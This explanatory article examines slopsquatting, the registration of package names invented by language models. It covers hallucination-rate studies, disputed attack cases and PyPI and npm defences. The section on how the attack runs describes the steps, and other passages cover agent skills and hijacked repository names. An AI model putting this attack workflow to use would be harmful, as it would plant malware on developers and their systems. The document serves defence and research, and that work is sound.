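# Slopsquatting: the term, the supply-chain threat and the responses of package registries

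## What slopsquatting is and where the word came from

Slopsquatting is registering a software package name that a language model has invented, in the hope that somebody will install it. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices such a name can publish malicious code under it, and anyone who then follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. The word dates from April 2025. The attack exploits an older weakness that has little to do with AI. Public registries give a package name to whoever asks for it first, and programmers install packages by name.

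### Packages, registries and package managers

Few programmers write all the code their programs need. For tasks such as reading a spreadsheet or fetching a web page, they use packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people have published under a name. A registry is the public service that stores packages and assigns their names. Python's registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm. A package manager is the program that fetches a named package and installs it. Python's is pip, and JavaScript's is also called npm. For example, typing "pip install requests" installs the popular Python package requests. Most packages depend on others, which the package manager fetches too. Together, these packages form the software supply chain, and an attack that reaches its victim through them is a supply-chain attack.

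The registries are open by design. Anyone with an email address can upload to PyPI or npm, and neither reviews a first upload, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of package names invented by recent models. PyPI receives so many uploads that it publishes them immediately and scans them afterwards, according to Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*, a podcast episode with two people who work on Python's security.

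Installing a package can also be risky because package managers may run its author's code during installation. Python's pip can run the package's setup.py file, and npm and Ruby's package manager, gem, also let authors run code at this point (Edge, *Typosquatting in package repositories*, 2016). This was still possible ten years later. In *AI vs Package Management* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt, who runs the package-data service ecosyste.ms, described an AI agent's installer that blocked npm's install scripts but ran setup.py from any PyPI package that came only as source code. Rust's package manager, Cargo, compiles and runs a build script from each package that has one, so *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) warns that adding the wrong package can do harm before the program starts. Turning off install-time code would only delay the risk, because a program that uses a package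 has to run the package's code eventually.

### Why a model writes a name that does not exist

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it does not look names up in a package registry unless it has a tool for doing so. Package names follow loose conventions, typically a word for the task with a prefix or suffix, so a name that fits them is a likely prediction whether or not anyone has published a package under it. A generated name that nobody has published is called a hallucinated name.

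Two studies offer some evidence about where the invented names come from. *We Have a Package for You!*, the 2024 study by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues that most later work takes as its baseline, found that 8.7% of the Python names its models invented were real JavaScript packages. Packages that had disappeared from PyPI, which the researchers had suspected were another source, accounted for only 133 names, or 0.17%. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) compared invented names with the prompts that produced them and found a related word in the prompt for between 52% and 57% of names, depending on the model. The test was generous, since one similar word anywhere in the prompt was enough, but the result is consistent with models assembling names from the task they are given.

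Churilov suggests two more reasons why models from different companies invent the same package names. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it, and every company trains on much the same tutorials. Models also apply naming conventions too broadly. The JavaScript framework Ember, for example, has a module named @ember/service, which looks like an installable package but comes only as part of Ember's main package. A model trained on working code that contains the name will readily recommend installing it.

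Spracklen and colleagues tried several settings that make a model discard improbable words, and the rate of invented names rose slightly. This suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable output rather than a fluke.

### How the attack runs

The attacker first asks ordinary programming questions of the models that other people use, then checks whether each package named in the answers exists in the registry. Any missing name is a candidate. This requires no access to the victim's computer and no tampering with the model. Churilov estimates that collecting nearly 200,000 answers costs about $1,160 in model fees. The attacker then uploads a malicious package under each promising name, which is free.

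Later, somebody else asks a similar question, and the same model or a related one gives the same package name. The attack depends on this repetition, since a name is useful to an attacker only if a model writes it again. A name that a model gives to every tenth user with a common problem is very useful.

The user then runs the install command. Before the attacker's upload, the command would have failed harmlessly with an error message, which was the user's only protection. Now the package manager finds a package with the exact name requested, downloads it and runs any install-time code it contains. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, merely checking that a recommended package exists doesn't help, because the attacker has already created it.

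Code that names a package does not install it. In the experiments of Spracklen and colleagues, only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command. In the other cases, a user would have to run the code, see it fail because a package was missing, and then install the package or ask the model what to install. Rust adds another step because Cargo downloads only the packages that a project lists in a separate file. Zheng and colleagues therefore do not treat an invented name in Rust source code as proof that anyone would have downloaded the package. Each step gives a person a chance to notice something odd, but a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands as well as write code, may complete them all without a person reading the name. Early definitions of slopsquatting described a human copying and pasting, while the later one in TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* describes "a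 developer or an AI agent" installing the package.

### How the word arose and spread

The danger was public for some time before it was called slopsquatting. The security researcher Bar Lanyado wrote about it as "AI package hallucinations". *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that a harmless test package Lanyado published under one such invented name, huggingface-cli, received 30,000 downloads in three months.

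The word came out of a conversation in April 2025 between Nesbitt and Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. They were discussing what they could learn from a registry's records of failed installs about the names that models invent. Nesbitt said that the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting". Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon with a short definition, called it "the AI brother of typosquatting" and credited Larson. Cimpanu explained in *AI slopsquatting... it's coming!* (2025) that the word combines "AI slop", a term of abuse for careless machine-made content, with "typosquatting", which means registering misspelled versions of real names.

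The University of Texas at San Antonio publicised the Spracklen study on 7 April (UTSA, 2025), so journalists had alarming figures and a memorable word to go with them in the same week. On 8 April the security company Socket published Gooding's *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (2025), which credited Larson with the word and Nesbitt with making it popular. Cimpanu's newsletter followed on 11 April. On 12 April the programmer Simon Willison quoted Nesbitt's definition on his widely read blog, and The Register published an interview with Larson. Help Net Security published *Package hallucination* (2025) on 14 April, and the security writer Bruce Schneier published a one-sentence post, *Slopsquatting*, at about the same time.

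Much of this coverage relies on the same two documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat*, for example, takes its account of the word's origin, its warning and its advice from Socket, which sells tools that scan packages. Gooding recommends those tools at the end of the article. The article also says that attackers "are catching on" but doesn't name any who had. A dozen headlines in April 2025 are therefore evidence that the word had spread, but they provide little evidence about attacks.

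Larson told The Register that it is difficult to count the attempted installs that result from invented names, and that people have a duty to check a model's output before they use it. Counting is difficult because a request to a registry includes the package's name but not where the name came from. The same failed request could result from a typing error, an outdated tutorial, or someone looking for a company's private package in the wrong place.

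Cimpanu answered readers who found the idea far-fetched by comparing it to typosquatting, which also looked impractical when researchers first described it but became one of the most common attacks on the software supply chain. The comparison is a fair reply to ridicule, but it gives no reason to expect slopsquatting to become as common.

By the summer of 2026, the idea and its vocabulary had spread beyond packages. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports that attackers had registered web addresses invented by models, including one resembling a national postal service's and one resembling a bank's. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes a demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

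### Is it just typosquatting?

Typosquatting began with web addresses. Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, showed in a bachelor's thesis how well it works on packages. Tschacher uploaded packages under about 200 wrong names to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry. Each contained a small program that reported the installation to Tschacher's server and warned the user of the mistake. Edge reports that over roughly two months the packages ran on machines at more than 17,000 internet addresses, of which 15,221 belonged to PyPI users, and that 43% of the installers had administrator rights. The number of addresses is not a count of people, and about a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace belonged to Amazon's cloud, where many installations are automatic.

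Gooding calls slopsquatting a twist on typosquatting that relies on AI mistakes instead of user mistakes. Typosquatting catches people who type reqeusts when they mean requests. In slopsquatting, the user correctly types the name a model gave them, but the model was wrong.

Typosquatters and slopsquatters also find names differently. A typosquatter can list misspellings of a popular package without observing anybody. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that an algorithm generated 166 of Tschacher's names in this way. A slopsquatter can do the same only if the names that models invent resemble real ones. Otherwise, the attacker has to prompt the models to find them. The resemblance also matters to defenders, because a filter that flags names too similar to existing packages will miss invented names that don't resemble any of them.

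The usual measure of similarity between two names is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dropping a letter from `requests` gives a distance of 1, and swapping two neighbouring letters, as in `reqeusts`, gives 2.

Spracklen and colleagues counted the edits separating each of 76,489 invented Python package names from the nearest real one. They found that 13.4% were one or two edits away, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were six or more, a distance at which two names usually have little in common. A filter that flagged only names within two edits of a real package would therefore miss about seven in eight of these invented names.

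Churilov's findings seem quite different. Of the 104 names that all five tested models invented, 54 (52%) were within a stricter limit of one edit from a registered package.

The studies measured different things, so their results don't show that invented names have moved closer to real ones since 2024. Spracklen and colleagues took every Python name invented by 16 models, and most of these names came from only one model. Churilov took the small set of invented names that five models had in common, for both PyPI and npm. Names that many models invent may well be shorter and more conventional than the rest. Churilov also compared names against larger registries, which makes a close match by chance more likely. PyPI had grown from about 573,000 packages in Spracklen and colleagues' count to about 857,000 names in Churilov's, and npm, which only Churilov included, has about 4.2 million names.

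This last effect is stronger than it looks, because a five-character name made of letters, digits and hyphens has about 400 possible neighbours at one edit and tens of thousands at two. Churilov used a limit of two edits in earlier versions of the study but dropped it because it now matches 81 of the 104 names, which makes it uninformative. The stricter limit no longer counts swapped letters, which are among the most common typing errors. Neither study checks whether anyone uses the nearby package. This matters because typosquatters imitate popular packages, so an invented name one edit from a forgotten upload is a near-typo only in a technical sense.

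Edit distance also does not explain why a name is wrong. Zheng and colleagues identified four recurring patterns among invented Rust names, which they take as signs of structured confusion. They point out that Rust code can refer to external packages and standard library modules in much the same form, so the two are easy to confuse.

Not all typosquats are close misspellings. When PyPI's developers discussed blocking names too close to those of popular packages, an analysis of 40 past typosquats found only 18 within two edits of their targets. Many attackers instead add a plausible word to a famous name or reverse its parts. In Tschacher's experiment, the program also searched users' command histories for other wrong names they had tried to install. It found names of built-in Python modules, names of unrelated tools such as git, and abbreviations such as scikit for scikit-learn. Users had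 typed these names deliberately, believing that such packages existed. Tschacher registered some of them for the second phase, with good results, nine years before the term slopsquatting was used.

That is the best argument for treating slopsquatting as a form of typosquatting, or at least as a close relative. Spracklen and colleagues treat it as a close relative, classing it as a variation of package confusion, the wider family of attacks that use misleading names. The registry plays the same part in both attacks, and the damage is the same. The Decoder's *Slopsquatting* distinguishes the two because slopsquatted names are complete fabrications and not typos of known libraries. Given the figures above, this is too strong as a claim about spelling.

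A better case for a separate word is that the attacker works differently. Tschacher had to get a program onto strangers' computers to learn which wrong package names they would use. A slopsquatter can query the model that produces the wrong names as often as needed, and the model gives the same wrong name to many people. This difference justifies a separate word, but it does not always show in the package. Someone who finds a malicious package named reqeusts cannot tell whether its publisher was targeting people who mistype the name or people who get it from a model, and the package will catch both.

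## How likely an invented name is to lead to malware

An invented name does harm only if a model writes it and somebody registers it and publishes malware under it. The alarming figures of April 2025 covered only the names that models write. There is much less evidence about who registers those names and why.

### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. About half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. For each sample, the researchers noted any package in an install command, then asked the model which packages the code needed and which would suit the original prompt. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of packages in January 2024.

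By this count, 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all made by OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. Articles on slopsquatting still quote these figures, although the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, to see how often the name recurred. It reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Most invented names therefore recur either every time or not at all, and an attacker can tell which by repeating the prompt. But the test covered only four models and only Python, and it repeated each prompt word for word. People with the same problem will phrase it differently, so they would probably get the same name less often than in the test.

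In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and collected one answer per question from each model, 199,840 in total. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented, the share of answers with at least one invented name, and the share of questions for which the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Invented mentions | Answers with an invented name | No usable code |
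|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate when measured by mentions and the best when measured by answers, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, is similar to the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed, at least among the strongest models.

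All five models in the study invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. On average, each came up 26 times, compared with fewer than two for the other names. An attacker therefore needs only a short list of names, and registering one can reach users of several companies' models.

These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's study, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names, which still appear, for example, in a talk abstract from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, for a conference that October. The largest error came from counting correct code as invention when a Python package has one name for installing and another for use in code, as beautifulsoup4 does with bs4. The earlier versions also relied on package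 lists from 2025 and so missed newer packages. For the new version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart, and the rates fell by about a fifth.

Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 are roughly where the best commercial models of 2024 were. The two studies share questions but collected package names differently, which makes the comparison less exact. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages and so collected almost four names per code sample. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, and found fewer than one per answer. A model that has to list packages may well invent more names than a model that is simply writing code, so the method could explain some of the difference or similarity between the two years.

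The newer study has other limits. Its models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and none could search the web or look up a package, as many coding agents can. Its questions have been public since January 2025, so companies may have trained on them, which would lower the measured rates. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) argue in *Package Hallucinations* that search and agents reduce invention but cannot eliminate it, and that even a fraction of a percent would add up to tens of thousands of invented names a day across all the code that models write.

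The rate of invented names depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) tested eight models, including very small open ones, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they produced did not exist. One model with about 1.5 billion parameters produced the most names, 100,896, and invented nearly half of them, so it strongly affects any pooled figure. Giving the models retrieved reference material cut the Python rate to 11.5%. The rate is also easy to miscalculate. It would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7% if the researchers had not recognised modules that come with Python. The rates of 2024 may still apply to people who run small models on their laptops, though probably not to customers of large companies.

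### How often somebody registers them

On 30 April 2026, Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names, a day after sending it privately to PyPI's security team and Socket. The list stayed public until 7 November, which allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. If it does, the listed names should have been registered more often than similar names that stayed private. Churilov wrote down the plan for this comparison before checking any registry.

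The main test compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. None of the 87 published names had been registered, while 2 of the 101 unpublished ones had. The registration rate was 2 percentage points lower for published names, the opposite of what was expected, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

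This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. Even if publication had tripled the registration rate from 1% to 3%, the result would still have been inside the interval. Churilov calculated that the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. Few people seem to have noticed the list. One public copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository. PyPI also already blocked many of the names, so outsiders could not have registered them. A list that circulated among attackers might have a very different effect.

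Overall, 2,282 names did not exist when a model wrote them. About six months later, 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered, after a median wait of 89 days. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 packages. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. The last had contained malware, according to a public database of malicious packages, and npm had removed it.

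Of every 1,000 answers from one of Churilov's models, between 22 and 34 will contain an invented name. If someone has registered 1.1% of invented names, that gives between 22 × 0.011 ≈ 0.24 and 34 × 0.011 ≈ 0.37 registered names per 1,000 answers. This would mean one infection for every 2,700 to 4,200 answers only if every registered name led to an infection.

The 1.1% is a share of distinct names, not the likelihood that an invented name leads to malware. The 22 to 34 answers, however, lean heavily towards recurring names, and only one of the 104 shared names was registered. An install can do harm only after the name is registered, and many users never install the package. Most importantly, a registrant is not necessarily an attacker, and Churilov knows of malware in one package out of 25.

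All of that makes the multiplication overstate the risk, but another error understates it. If an attacker registers a name before the model gives its answer, both studies count the name as a real package. The measured rate of invention therefore leaves out the most dangerous names, which is why Spracklen and colleagues call their own rate a lower bound. Churilov found that at least 23 names suggested by the models had hosted malware that the registries later removed, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. npm now holds each of its 13 names with an empty package, so an attacker cannot simply register them again. The overlap proves that models suggest names that malware authors have chosen, but not that those authors got the names from a model, since a typosquatter could have picked the same ones.

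### Has anyone used an invented name in an attack?

Calling a malicious package a slopsquatting attack should require evidence that a model wrote the name before anyone registered it, and that the registrant chose it for that reason. It is not enough that the name was unregistered, because attackers can find unregistered names without using a model. In *npx Confusion*, for example, Eriksen describes following a software project's own documentation, which gave a command for a package that nobody had published.

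Bar Lanyado's experiment involved no attacker, but it showed that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool comes in a package called huggingface_hub. The figure of 30,000 downloads is harder to interpret. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own errors could have caused them. User error is quite plausible, since huggingface-cli is the command that runs the real tool. Experienced programmers repeated the mistake, whatever its source. Alibaba had put the wrong install command in one of its public projects, and Hugging Face, which makes the real tool, had used Lanyado's package in one of its own.

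Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the npm package name react-codeshift on 14 January 2026 after finding it in 237 code repositories on GitHub. The name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 model-written "agent skills" (instruction files that coding agents load and follow) to one project. The skills included instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads and runs a package in one step.

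Almost all of the 237 repositories were copies of the original project, and one user had pasted the file into more than 30 repositories. The name had to be invented only once and then spread as people copied it, which is a different mechanism from the repeated prompting that Spracklen and colleagues tested. After Eriksen claimed the name, it drew about 74 downloads on the first day and then one to four a day. New npm packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from automated mirrors and scanners on their first day and none afterwards, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the instructions. That inference is reasonable, but download counts don't show who is downloading. An attacker who claimed the name first could have had those installs, but there would have been few of them.

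Agents also fetch repositories and skills by name, and *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), the July study behind the HalluSquatting demonstration, extends the attack to both. When a user asks an assistant to copy a repository, the assistant chooses an owner and a project name and fetches that repository directly. If it invents the owner, an attacker can register an account under that name. Skills are a little harder to squat, because an agent may search the skill registry first and install the top result. If the name it searches for is already taken, the attacker has to publish a competing skill and try to outrank the real one.

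The strongest claim of a real attack comes from the security company Koi Security, which in October 2025 reported PhantomRaven, a set of 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package looked harmless but listed a dependency at an outside web address, so npm fetched code from the publisher's server during installation. Koi wrote that the publisher had chosen the names to exploit model hallucinations, and that some projects had included the packages because of AI recommendations. One of the packages was named unused-imports, while the real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

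Koi's report contains no model output to support this claim. Koi could easily have tested it by asking models from before the campaign, which were still available, for such a package. There are also simpler explanations for the names. Misal and Raj (2026) analysed 88 later packages for the security company Endor Labs in *The Return of PhantomRaven*. They also call the names slopsquatting, but they explain one large group as a bet that developers would leave off a prefix. That is a human mistake, and the name unused-imports fits it well. Other names in Koi's list, such as airbnb-calendar and @gitlab-test/npm-v10, look more like attempts at dependency confusion, in which somebody publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one.

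It isn't clear that PhantomRaven's publisher was an attacker. In March 2026 the publisher told Endor Labs that they had no malicious intent and had collected the data to show companies their weaknesses and perhaps earn rewards for reporting them. Koi had described the theft of credentials, but Misal and Raj found that the code collected email addresses and details of the victim's systems, and apparently no passwords or keys. Misal and Raj were not fully persuaded by the publisher's explanation, because the packages never told users about any research, the publisher kept changing accounts, and the code gathered far more than a test would need. They still softened the language of their article.

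Aikido has also presented unused-imports as a possible slopsquatting case, without mentioning that the package comes from the same campaign. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that it was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and suggests that AI recommendations, outdated documentation or existing projects may be the reason. Durnas believes that slopsquatting is happening but concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

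The npm campaign of August 2026 was much more clearly malicious. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes 788 packages that download a remote-control program and data stealer as soon as a program loads them. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, dates the wave to 4–6 August and treats the use of AI hallucinations as a fact. Despite its own title, OpenSourceMalware says only that the names appear to be slopsquatted "or randomly generated", and it gives no evidence that a model had ever suggested checkout-mobile-bnpl, the package it examines in detail. Its analysts suspect a link to an earlier campaign of more than 250 packages, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as dependency confusion.

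Reports therefore disagree about whether an attack has happened. As late as July 2026, nine months after Koi's announcement, a general reference account of slopsquatting still listed no reported cases. The best candidate since then is probably the one malicious package among Churilov's 25, which made no headlines. Models wrote its name in April 2026, before anyone had registered the package. For the other malicious packages, there is no record of a model writing the name before it was registered.

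Even so, the registrant may have thought of the name independently, and a package recorded as malware may have come from a researcher rather than an attacker. Between October 2024 and January 2025, according to OpenSourceMalware, researchers seeking rewards for finding weaknesses were responsible for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages that entered OSV, the database Churilov used. Stronger evidence would be a single publisher whose malicious packages matched too many names from earlier model answers to be a coincidence. Researchers who keep dated records of those answers, as Churilov did, could look for such a publisher.

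## How registries can keep invented names from attackers

A slopsquatter can use an invented name only if the registry lets them register it. PyPI and npm can block the name in advance, refuse it because it resembles an existing one, or let someone else register it first. Failing that, they can remove the malware once it appears. They adopted these rules to deal with older problems, chiefly typosquatting, but the rules also stop many invented names. Neither registry seems to have announced a measure aimed specifically at names that models invent. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, wrote on PyPI's blog in 2025 and 2026 about phishing, stolen publishing tokens, expired email domains and a security audit, but not about invented names. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* page, unchanged since July 2024, covers typosquatting and dependency confusion.

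### Blocking names in advance

PyPI's administrators keep a list of names that nobody can register. PyPI's *Common questions* gives the example of requirements.txt. The command "pip install -r requirements.txt" installs everything on a project's list of packages, but people who forget the "-r" request a package called requirements.txt. PyPI blocks the name to protect them from malware. The same reasoning applies to an invented name, since people will request it by mistake and blocking it would not harm any existing project. PyPI also refuses the names of modules that come with Python.

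The authority for the list comes from Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) 541, PyPI's policy on who may hold a name. According to PyPI's *Name Retention*, which reproduces the policy, maintainers can declare names unavailable for security reasons before anyone misuses them.

PyPI has blocked names in bulk before. In the forum thread *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, a contributor to the Linux distribution Fedora reported that PyPI's administrators had blocked every Python package name that Fedora used and PyPI lacked. The contributor would have preferred placeholder packages, each with an explanation, but an administrator replied that blocking a whole list was easier than settling disputes over placeholders. The block also affected libiio, a real project on the list, whose maintainer heard that the name was taken and published under a different one. PyPI had no way to tell who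 the rightful maintainer was.

In the same thread, an administrator invited people to email lists of misspelled names to block, because PyPI had no way to generate them. Researchers can generate lists of invented names. In April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI Security and Socket and asked which of the names an outsider could register.

PyPI Security replied that 41 of the Python names could still be registered under its list of prohibited names and its rules for comparing names. Churilov counted 109 Python names at the time, and a later recount found 121, so PyPI was already refusing roughly two thirds of them. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names could be registered. Of the other six, four belonged to the Ember organisation, one was an existing package, and one was a security-holding placeholder, an empty package that npm substitutes for a malicious one it has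 removed.

Socket could assess the npm names but could not block them. npm, which GitHub owns, had no suitable channel for reporting a list of names. Its security mailbox no longer accepted messages from outsiders, and its support portal sent Churilov to a programme that pays for reports of security flaws.

Earlier versions of the study had 53 registrable names, 41 on PyPI and 12 on npm. That count is not current, because Churilov later removed 33 of the 121 Python names, mostly because they came from correct code. At least 8 of PyPI's 41 names are still on the list, but the exact number is unknown because PyPI Security didn't say which names it meant. All 12 npm names remain on the list.

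Churilov could not look up which names PyPI prohibits. According to *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, an older forum thread, PyPI's public interfaces do not show this, so a blocked name looks the same as an available one. An attacker can find out by trying to register the name, but a careful researcher will not do that.

### Which names to block, and how many

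Registries' own logs are better evidence than a list like Churilov's, which shows what models write in answer to a fixed set of questions but not what people then try to install. When a package manager requests a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns a "404 not found" error and can record the name. Registries should block the most requested missing names first, because an attacker could do the most harm with them.

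The logs don't show where a name came from. This matters much less for blocking names than for counting slopsquatting attempts, because malware published under a name would reach the user wherever the name came from.

Nesbitt has heard these logs described as "toxic waste". Every entry is a name somebody tried to install, so a leaked log would give attackers a list of targets. It would also expose the names of private packages, which attackers using dependency confusion otherwise have to find in leaked files and error messages, one company at a time. A registry therefore has to analyse the logs itself or share them with a few people it trusts, rather than publish them for volunteers to analyse.

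A registry could try to block every invented name. Spracklen and colleagues recorded 205,474 of them across Python and JavaScript, and their edit-distance analysis covered 76,489 Python names. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) reports that people created about 130,000 new projects on PyPI in 2025. At that rate, the 76,489 Python names equal about seven months of new projects. A registry can block a name by adding a database entry, without creating a package.

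The harder problem is that other people will want the names. Models tend to invent sensible names for useful software, which is partly why the names are convincing. In Churilov's study, somebody registered 22 of the 1,746 invented Python names within about six months. At that rate, a block on all 76,489 names would prevent about 960 registrations in six months (76,489 × 22/1,746), or about 1,900 a year.

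This is a rough estimate, since the two studies used different models. Some of those registrants would be attackers, and many of the others would pick another name. But PyPI received little more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and Hopper reports that Fiedler, PyPI's only full-time safety employee, handled them with a handful of volunteers and outside reporters. Even a few hundred disputes about names would add noticeably to that work. Fiedler's post also depends on outside money. PyCon US's *Sponsor Presentations* describes its support from Alpha-Omega, a fund whose backers include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all make models that Churilov tested.

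A short list is a much better use of a registry's effort. All five models invented the same 100 names, excluding four that belong to Ember, and these account for 2,551 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names in Churilov's data, or 40%. The real benefit would be smaller, because that figure comes from the same answers that produced the list, and PyPI already blocks some of the names. Newer models will also invent other names, so somebody would have to update the list, but one person could review 100 names in a day.

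### Refusing names that are too similar

Both registries also refuse some names automatically. When PyPI looks up a package, it normalizes the name by ignoring capitalization and treating hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character, so My_Package and my-package are one name. For new names it applies a stricter version, "ultranormalization", which removes the punctuation, turns the letters i and l into the digit 1, and turns o into 0. For example, bloom-filter and BloomFilter both become b100mf11ter. PyPI refuses a new name if it matches an existing one after these changes.

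The rule sometimes blocks honest programmers. In *Package name "too similar" to an existing project*, the developer of a small search tool describes being unable to publish it as multisearch, apparently because multi-search existed. The error message didn't include the name of the conflicting project. The rule also misses ordinary misspellings, because names that differ by a missing or swapped letter still differ after all these changes.

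A stricter rule would compare names by edit distance, and PyPI's developers have discussed one since 2021. jspeed-meyers (2021), in *Reduce Typosquatting Harm via Social Distancing for Top PyPI Packages*, proposed refusing any new name within two edits of one of the 1,000 most downloaded packages, so PyPI would not have to judge intent. Of the 40 past typosquats that the developers considered, 18 were within two edits of the name they imitated, and 29 imitated one of the top 1,000 packages. The rule would therefore have stopped between 7 and 18 of them, depending on how many met both conditions.

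Dustin Ingram, one of PyPI's maintainers, replied that PyPI had already tried a milder tool, which only alerted administrators to similar names, and had removed it because it was "far too noisy" even for that. Programmers like short names, and many legitimate short names are within two edits of each other. Another developer suggested letting the limit grow with the length of the new name, from one edit for names of up to five characters to two for six to ten and three for anything longer. jspeed-meyers was open to this and also suggested exempting packages with names shorter than five characters, since only one of the 40 attacks had imitated such a package. PyPI adopted neither version, and the issue was still open in February 2025.

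PyPI's code now contains a narrower check, which compares each new name with predictable misspellings of the 200 projects that other packages rely on most. The function raises an error when it finds a match, but PyPI's published reasons for refusing a name don't include such a match, so it may only alert an administrator. PyPI does clearly enforce ultranormalization, the list of prohibited names, and the ban on names that belong to Python's own modules or to existing projects.

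Even the 2021 proposal would have done little about invented names, because most of the names Spracklen and colleagues collected were more than two edits from any real package, let alone one of the top 1,000. A rule that protected every package would do better against names that several models invent. Of the 88 Python names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 49 were one edit from a registered package, and these made up 62% of the mentions. But PyPI has so many packages that such a rule would also turn away many honest programmers, the problem Ingram described.

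npm's rule is simpler. Since December 2017, npm has removed the punctuation from each new name and refused it if the result matches an existing package. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* gives the example of react-native, whose existence prevents anyone from registering reactnative or react_native. The rule had a gap, though. npm once allowed capital letters, and Dark Reading's *Npm Packages Vulnerable to Old-School Weapon* reports that nothing stopped people from registering lowercase copies of those older names. npm also says that it can detect typosquats and block them, without explaining how. Neither measure will catch an invented name that doesn't resemble a real one.

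### Letting somebody else hold the name

npm offers a stronger defence in the form of scopes. A scope is a prefix such as @ember/ that belongs to one user or organisation, and only its owner can publish under it. This is why the four @ember names on Churilov's list are harmless, although every model invented them. Models also invented @opentelemetry/auto, and an attacker can't use that either, because the OpenTelemetry project owns the scope. The protection works without anyone predicting the invented name. It fails if the model leaves out the scope or invents one that nobody owns, since an attacker could then open an account under that name.

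PyPI has no scopes, but two companion draft proposals, *PEP 752* and *PEP 755*, would let organisations reserve a prefix. Lev argues in *PEP 752* that PyPI's automatic protection against typosquatting is insufficient, and Lev (2024) sets out in *PEP 755* how PyPI would apply reserved prefixes. An opponent in the discussion of *PEP 752* objected that they would put corporations above volunteers and give PyPI's administrators more work. Reserved prefixes would also not protect names that start with a common word or abbreviation rather than an organisation's name.

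One such prefix is "mcp-", used by many packages for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. In May 2026 a two-person project called SquatGuard registered a large number of unused mcp- names on PyPI and published harmless packages under them. This is defensive registration, or claiming a name so that an attacker can't. The page for one package, *mcp-verify* (2026), tells visitors that an AI hallucination may have sent them there and directs them to a guide to security risks in language-model applications.

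One of the founders explained the project in *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on the main Python forum. Large companies were encouraging people with little technical knowledge to let models write and run code, and many of them were using PyPI for the first time. The founder wanted to protect them before attackers noticed the invented names, and was willing to hand the job to an institution.

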